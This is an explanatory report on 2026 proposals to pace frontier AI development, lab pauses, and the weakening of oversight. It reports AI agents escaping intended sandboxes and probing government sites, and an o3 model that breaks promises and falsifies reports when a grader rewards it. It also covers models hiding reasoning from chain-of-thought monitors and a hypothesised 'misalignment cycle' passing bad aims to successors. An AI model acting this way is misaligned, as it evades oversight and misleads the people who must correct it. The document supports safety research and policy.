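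Verification can change this if the labs make the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose monthly for ten months, and a lab that catches the other cheating races from then on. A lab that keeps the agreement throughout gets 30 points. One that cheats and is found out after a month gets 4 points for that month and 2 for each of the other nine, a total of 22. Cheating scores higher than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for more than five months. Inspectors therefore don't need to be perfect, but they need to find cheating before the cheater gains more than it will lose once both labs are racing.

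Research automation makes this harder. A few hidden months of rapid self-improvement could give a lab a permanent lead, so its competitors' threat to start racing again would no longer deter it.

The table may, however, exaggerate the conflict. People who believe that an uncontrolled race could end in disaster for everyone might rate a joint slowdown above winning. If the 3s and 4s swap places, each lab does best by copying the other, and the labs race only because they don't trust each other. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did fits this version better. In that case, just showing everyone how many people at competing labs share the concern helps. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing, and said he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

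But labs can't easily make such a deal by themselves. Companies that agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, as signatories at both Google and OpenAI mentioned. Coordination between countries is also a problem. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that American labs could probably coordinate and that an arms race with China was the much larger danger.

The technical tools are at an early stage. Mowshowitz points to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, which suggests that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could then repeat a sample of a lab's declared work and check that the results matched. This wouldn't reveal a data centre the lab had kept secret.

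### Do the warnings serve the companies?

When a company warns that its product may soon be too powerful to control, it is also advertising the product. After Anthropic's June essay, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported on the sceptics, including the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who spoke of a "hype train". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the timing. Days before the essay appeared, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

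Investors might well pay more for a company that seems close to automating AI research. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading labs, because the others would have to stop while still behind. Joseph Krisciunas, an OpenAI employee, called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit its interests.

Still, hype is an incomplete explanation. A pause would delay the products that investors are paying for, so offering to accept one is an unlikely way to raise a share price. Anthropic had been publishing rules for dangerous models since 2023, long before the share offering. Hype explains the employees' behaviour less well than the companies'. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signatories were anonymous, so they gained no personal publicity. Fortune reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned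 in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

But most people risked very little by signing. They asked a government to develop something for later use and committed no lab to anything. Many employees probably also own shares in the companies whose technology they describe as so powerful. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of sincerity because they delayed its research, although OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and so had other good reasons to stop. A self-interested warning can still be correct, so the critics' points are mainly a reason to give more weight to evidence from people who don't work for the labs.

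### Those who want to stop now

Other critics thought the signatories had asked for far too little. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed the call, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety.

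Nate Soares of MIRI critiqued *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. He objected to the opening, which says that a better future is possible but not guaranteed. By his account, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, and engineers who disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once. He also thought that security measures and oversight would be useless once recursive self-improvement was properly under way. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Even so, he called the statement progress and welcomed its clarity about automated research.

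Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. A more basic disagreement is over how much warning people can expect. Building a way to slow down first and deciding later when to use it makes sense if the danger grows visibly over several years. But if a lab could pass the critical point during a few months of internal work, waiting for clear evidence might mean acting too late. The signatories left this question open by not proposing what should trigger a slowdown. An immediate international ban would need much the same inspections, though, because a lab or country that ignored it could also gain a decisive lead.

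### OpenAI pauses again

On 3 September, state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published an essay on weakening oversight, and Chan and colleagues published their policy paper, which expressed the feedback loop in equations.

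On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant it to use only a stored copy of the web. The company stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

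This pause was shorter than the one in the summer but covered much more. The incident also undermined OpenAI's argument that the training was safe, which relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

OpenAI paused alone, which the simple version of the prisoner's dilemma predicts no lab will do. It probably did so because both pauses were short and dealt with faults in its own systems that could have harmed the company as well as others. It's much less clear that any lab would stop for six months because AI in general was advancing too quickly. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it expected to pause again.

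The signatories had addressed their request to the US government. President Donald Trump agreed in September with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

OpenAI tightened its own procedures instead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous as theirs.

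In November it described a system for tracking and stopping AI work. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the order. Before that, noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it could take an hour under the August rules.

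### Outsiders inside the labs

A lab's promise to slow down is more credible if outsiders can check whether the lab has kept it. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would too. In October Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This arrangement is stronger than the one for METR's review of the February risk report, because Anthropic had the right to block that review.

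OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Their questions include whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may tell the public what it could not examine.

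Transluce has a narrower job. Its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that access limited to set topics was not the employee-level access Altman had pledged. These limits matter for pacing because a team allowed to study only one set of tests can't confirm that a lab has stopped training a new model elsewhere.

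### Proposals for shared limits

On 30 November OpenAI proposed rules for the whole industry. Labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be one way to tell when it is approaching a limit, and OpenAI published its own past scores to encourage a common standard.

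OpenAI's proposal goes further than *Pacing the Frontier* because it describes a rule that could hold a lab back. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. In June, Anthropic had listed conditions for a credible pause, including a choice of what would trigger it and who would judge. The labs had not agreed on either by December.

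The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The list doesn't include a way to set the pace of development, although independent checks could become part of one. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI.

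## September 2026: why weakening oversight became the central warning

*Pacing the Frontier* had asked for a way to slow AI development in case AI got ahead of people's ability to control it. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about how little anyone understands such systems. It reported that OpenAI's main method of checking on its models was already becoming less reliable (Pachocki, 2026).

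He also expects AI to drive more and more of its own development over the next few years, but weaker oversight would be dangerous even if AI progress didn't suddenly accelerate.

### Grown, then tested

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because training repeats one simple step using a vast amount of compute. Researchers can find individual mechanisms in the network, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they can't fully explain how it works. He writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the company.

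This would matter less if training reliably gave models the right aims. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which means a model tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, which means it acts on good principles even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. He worries more about value alignment, because a model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations that training never covered. It should also behave the same way whether or not it thinks people are supervising it.

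Labs have two main ways to train for this. In the first, an AI scores the model's actions against written principles during reinforcement learning. This works well on average, but depends on which situations the training included. The second builds on what the model learned in pretraining, for instance by adding text that encourages good behaviour. Later training on very hard goals can weaken the effect, because the model may learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets the result.

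The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a real failure of this kind. The agents had learned in training not to manipulate people, and they didn't try to, but they ignored other limits that follow from the same values.

Testing a model before using it can also fail to reveal bad aims. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent case in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to have bad aims.

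### A promise to a supervisor

A model that behaves well because its developers want it to looks the same as one that behaves well because it expects a high score, as long as the score rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind of model, which they call a reward-seeker, by making the score conflict with the developers' wishes.

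The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automatic process that scores the model's work) rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In another copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

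They then compared the two copies:

**influence of the grader = how often the model does something when the grader wants it − how often it does it when the grader wants the opposite**

The result is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the leadership. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

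| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader wants the task finished | Broke its promise: grader wants honesty | Influence of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% rate is as worrying as the 87% rate, because a lab that rewarded honesty in its tests would see a model that nearly always kept its promise, and the results alone wouldn't show that the model's honesty depended on the grader. Without any of the invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case.

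A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, produced the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more often, but their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four sets the researchers examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

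The researchers had first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They also checked it on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. For one of these, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the grader's influence on coding style was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

These are strong results, but they come mostly from intermediate versions of one model. Safety training might have changed them, and they may not hold for other models. As part of a training course, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This might be because Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, but that is a guess.

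### Why a habit spreads when nobody rewards it

Developers don't set out to reward thinking about the grader. A habit can still spread if it tends to occur in the attempts that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how selection changes the frequency of a trait. In its simplest form:

**change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with the score ÷ average score**

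For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and reasons about the grader in 40 of them. It succeeds in 30 of those 40 and in 30 of the other 60. If training kept only the 60 successful attempts, the share with reasoning about the grader would rise from 40% to 50%. The equation gives the same 10-point increase: (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 0.60 = 0.10. Real training adjusts the weights more gently, but in the same direction.

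The researchers simulated this with a very simple model. They rewarded only the quality of its actions and varied how common an unrelated trait was among the good ones. The trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied poor ones, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a broader mathematical framework for the same question. The framework breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it. The researchers checked it in several training setups. It predicts that, with fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier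 toy model, *Physics of RL*, had led to a similar hypothesis.

If a lab spreads 10,000 practice attempts over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can help in about 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000. This is a problem for developers because the usual fix for a model that has learned a narrow trick is to train it on more varied tasks. So far this is a prediction, so it deserves less weight than the measurements on o3.

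### Reading the reasoning

If a model can behave well for the wrong reasons, it helps to see how it decided what to do. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI checks this text for signs of bad intentions or errors. For example, an agent might report that it has fixed a program after writing in its reasoning that it couldn't find the fault and would change the test instead. A monitor can catch this even if the final report leaves it out.

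The method depends on what developers reward in training. If they penalised a model whenever it wrote about cheating, they would reward it for not cheating, but also for cheating without writing about it. OpenAI has therefore tried to score only the results rather than the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, partly to avoid pressure to tidy it up. The company also wanted to stop competitors from training models on the text, but Pachocki says this reason was less important.

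In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) explained why a model's written reasoning is informative. Because of how they work, current models have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and they struggle to keep information out of it even when told to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki wrote with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called monitoring this reasoning promising but acknowledged that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

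By September 2026 Pachocki was reporting that OpenAI could rely on it less and less, for a combination of reasons:

- **Reasoning now mixes with communication.** Agents write to people, to other agents and to software tools while they work. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages, so it's harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
- **Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.** What a model writes down may therefore say less about how it reached a decision.
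- **Models can do more without writing anything down.** Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't reason in words, and a monitor has nothing to read in those cases.

Pachocki bases this on OpenAI's internal evaluations but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell from the essay how fast the decline is. The experiments on o3 give some idea of the gap between what models write and what they do. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written sign of the motive. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

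Automating research worsens the mixing of reasoning and communication, because research agents need to communicate constantly. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

### Eight hundred changes a day

Those agents also produce more than people can read. Suppose a team's reviewers can properly check 100 code changes a day, and one change in a hundred has a serious fault. When the team makes 100 changes a day, the reviewers catch the faulty one. If agents raise output to 800 a day, eight changes will have serious faults. Reviewers who check 100 of them at random will catch one faulty change on average and miss seven. They could try to read all 800, but a change that used to get 24 minutes of review would get three.

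A team can have an AI choose which changes people read. If it picks out 100 changes that include seven of the eight faults, people can catch those seven and only one gets through, so reading a small share of the work isn't necessarily careless. But the team's safety then depends on the fault the AI missed, which is likely to be of a kind that AI has trouble detecting.

The labs already work like this when they monitor agents for bad behaviour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. Since the monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, people read at most about one in a million of the total. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions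 were sent for further review.

The volume of agent work is growing too. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work in November, compared with 3.1 in mid-August. Labs also have a strong incentive to remove the people who slow things down. Anthropic reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so cutting out the waiting would make them about five times as fast. Some of the delay is presumably due to engineers being away from their desks, but a lab in a race will still notice it.

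### Losing the ability to notice

More reviewers would help only if they could recognise faults. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They expect automation to widen the gap if researchers stop working with the code themselves and so lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice when a result looks wrong. AI systems might also produce results that are harder to understand, perhaps because they use unfamiliar mathematics.

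The evidence for a loss of expertise is weaker than the evidence for the review bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues quote a lab's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Any loss of expertise from Anthropic's shift away from junior hires would take years to appear. No lab has published a test of whether its researchers have become worse at finding faults, although a lab could fairly easily plant faults and count how many its researchers find.

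Chan and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. Programmers once wrote instructions that closely matched what the machine did. Most now write in languages that other software translates into such instructions. They have lost detailed knowledge of the machine's instructions, but they can build far more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. However, the translation software follows fixed rules that people wrote and can inspect, whereas nobody can inspect an AI agent's judgement in the same way.

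### How a flaw could reach the next model

Unlike an ordinary software bug, a flaw in a model that helps train other models could spread to them. AI systems already generate and filter training data, score answers during reinforcement learning, and help build and interpret the tests for new models. Suppose a model tends to mistake confidence for accuracy. If a lab uses it to score its successor's answers, the successor will learn to sound confident. If the same model also helps write the tests, they may not reveal the problem, and the successor may then score the next model's answers.

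Pistillo and colleagues call the more dangerous version a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with bad aims influences the training and testing of its successor. The successor ends up with bad aims and greater abilities, and does the same to the next model. Each generation might be harder for people to check than the last, especially once AI also decides which research to pursue.

Whether a flaw would survive several generations depends on how independent the tests are. If each round of testing has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and looks for it in a different way, the flaw has only about a 3% chance of surviving five rounds. But if every round relies on AI systems with the same blind spot, five rounds may be no better than one. Labs therefore have good reason to keep some tests designed by people or by quite different AI systems.

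Labs are known to use AI to train and test new models, but the cycle itself is an inference. Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of it "illustrative" and present it as something that could happen. The o3 results make it more plausible because they show that reinforcement learning can produce a tendency the developers didn't want and might not see, but they don't show that one model passed this tendency to another.

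### Could AI do the safety work?

The same automation could also make AI safer. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment, while finding ways for people to stay involved. He argues that concrete progress on alignment has usually accompanied progress in AI generally. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only when models learned to reason in words. An automated researcher could try far more ideas than a small human team, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment showed that agents can already do this when their results can be clearly scored.

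Alignment research often lacks a reliable measure of progress. Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it's harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. An automated researcher that has learned to please graders might find methods that improve the safety score without improving safety. People would then need to check its work, so the shortage of reviewers would remain. Automated alignment research could still help, because checking a good idea can be much easier than having it. It will probably help most with questions whose answers people can verify, and least with the question of whether the automated researcher is itself trustworthy.

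AI work is in some ways easier to oversee than human work. Agents leave detailed logs, and a lab can monitor them all the time, which human employees would rightly object to. Automation could also free up time for oversight, though Chan and colleagues add that researchers might spend it making AI more capable instead.

OpenAI has some encouraging results as well. Pachocki says Astra is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol because of methods the company had long been developing. But Sol is an easy model to improve on, given how often it cheated in METR's tests. And if OpenAI is less able to rely on reading Astra's reasoning, it has a weaker basis for judging why Astra behaves better. In a separate study, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and found evidence that this can make models behave better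 more broadly. If that holds at larger scale, good habits could spread through the same pressures that spread bad ones.

Pachocki thinks monitoring can improve. Researchers could learn more about how different training goals interact, to help keep a model's reasoning informative. They could also train monitors that read the network's internal activity as well as its words. Anthropic's detection of grader awareness in Opus 4.8 suggests that reading internal activity can reveal things a model doesn't write down. Even so, he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

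In his view, no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He says labs should expect to slow down voluntarily until they share minimum safety standards, rather than continue at full speed while waiting for these methods to work. Two days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote more bluntly that his company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

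Pachocki also acknowledged the best reason to keep developing AI, which is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, above all in computer security. He wants outside bodies, such as auditors, government agencies or international organisations, to enforce the safety standards. OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

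## September 2026: the feedback loop in equations

Pachocki's essay was mainly about people losing sight of what their AI systems do. The paper he co-wrote with Chan and others, which appeared the same month, is about the danger that AI progress becomes too fast to manage. Its 22 authors, who also include Clark, Davidson, and the neural network pioneers Hinton and Bengio, argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years. They think the evidence so far, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, suggests that this could trigger a software-driven intelligence explosion.

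Their mechanism is a loop. Better AI systems can do more research and do it faster, which adds to a lab's effective workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Computer chips have had a similar loop for decades, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on the old ones, but people still had to do much of the work in every round. In a lab that automates its research, AI speeds up a growing share of the work, and under full automation it speeds up all of it.

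### Millions of researchers

The estimate of the workforce is a single division. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

**workforce = tokens a company can generate in a day ÷ tokens needed for one researcher's day of work**

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion (10^13) tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's daily work, OpenAI has enough compute for 20 million AI researchers. The number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier labs currently employ.

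This estimate applies only once AI systems match expert researchers, and it assumes they then cost about as much to run as today's models. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for its customers.

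But the cost of running AI is falling quickly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and that better software accounts for a substantial part of the drop. They expect that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

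They also suggest imagining that labs had only a tenth of their current researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically, so vastly more researchers should speed it up. But this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ten-thousandth researcher on a problem usually adds much less than the tenth.

### The equation

To find out whether the loop would keep accelerating, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

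**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

*A* is the quality of AI software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

**growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β**

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless the workforce grows too.

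While people do the research, better software doesn't increase their number. After full automation, *A* and *E* rise together. If an improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then doubling *A* doubles *E*. Chan and colleagues assume the same relationship when an improvement makes the AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. *E* is then equal to *A* times a constant, and the equation becomes:

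**growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)**

Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps improving by the same percentage each year, and if *r* is below 1, that percentage falls.

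The ratio is roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles. It is convenient because researchers can estimate it from past data, while people still do the work.

Forethought explains the threshold with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. Suppose one system has to write two papers to double the efficiency of the software. This takes two months, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling requires six papers, two systems need three months. If the one after that requires 18, four systems need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, two systems finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting faster. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether the work needed for a doubling grows faster than the workforce.

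### Seventeen months or nine years

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. A tenfold increase in pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.

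The right-hand column of the table, which is not from the paper, uses λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0 in the same equation to show how much the result depends on these two numbers.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.76 times | 1.23 times |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
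| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine | About 17 months | About 107 months |
| Pace at the end | About 11 times the starting pace | About 15% of the starting pace |

By the end of the first case, a lab would make as much progress in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace. In the second, the same total improvement takes almost nine years, and progress is still slowing down.

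Both columns scale with the length of the first doubling. If millions of new AI researchers arrived at once, progress would probably speed up suddenly, before the feedback loop had any effect, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time would drop to a month or two. Starting from one month, the nine doublings in the first case would take less than four months. Even an *r* of 0.7 could then be alarming. Forethought calculates that it would bring about a 30-fold improvement in the first year, perhaps similar to how fast the best AI systems improve now with the help of more and better hardware.

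The paper's example sets λ at 1.40, which looks high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard version of this economic model caps λ at 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping *r* at 1.39 would lengthen the 17 months to about 23, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio.

If the first case simply continued, the equation would give infinite progress after about 19 months, but Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. It's unclear how far away these limits are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) after full automation. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement, but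 on that assumption the example would not reach the limits, because nine doublings are a factor of only 512.

### How well anyone knows r

The estimates of *r* come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared its growth with gains in the efficiency of that field's software. A 90% credible interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model and data are sound.

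| Field | 90% credible interval for *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals extend well below it. For language models, the most relevant of the three fields, the lower end of the interval is only just above 1.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because the data are poor. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a way of wiring deep networks that today's language models depend on and that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

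Their second method compares the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 with the growth in training efficiency. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. To some extent, this method has the opposite flaw, because it ignores the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would raise the estimate.

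Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4 after allowing for improvements that efficiency measures miss. It fell to between 0.5 and 2 when they also allowed for fixed hardware. Both later co-wrote the paper with Chan, so the two papers aren't independent assessments.

The equation also may not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists tested it on economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that effort many times over. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number would make infinite progress at once. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

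It also isn't obvious what *A* should measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that if *A* is efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", with more and more AI researchers of the same ability. This could understate the danger, because a lab could also make its AI researchers smarter, and perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. But nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a scale that would fit the equation.

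### A million researchers and one set of computers

The 17-month example ignores limits on compute, although a lab's AI researchers would all have to run their experiments on the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research money on compute and the rest on people. In a simple economic model, the share of spending on an input shows how much the output depends on it. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the effective value of *r* is therefore a third as large. That would bring every central estimate below 1. Of the three intervals above, only the one for language models would still reach 1, at its upper end.

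This correction could be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how well research labour can replace compute. Researchers can sometimes learn as much from one well-designed experiment as from ten careless ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose salaries rise by 10% relative to the price of computing. If labs respond by increasing their compute per employee by more than 10%, the elasticity is above 1 and the two inputs are good substitutes. If the elasticity is below 1, neither input is much use without the other.

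| Labour and compute | Elasticity | What an explosion on fixed hardware requires |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | Above 1 | λ greater than β, so *r* above 1 |
| In between | Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share greater than β |
| Poor substitutes | Below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last requirement fairly implausible. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

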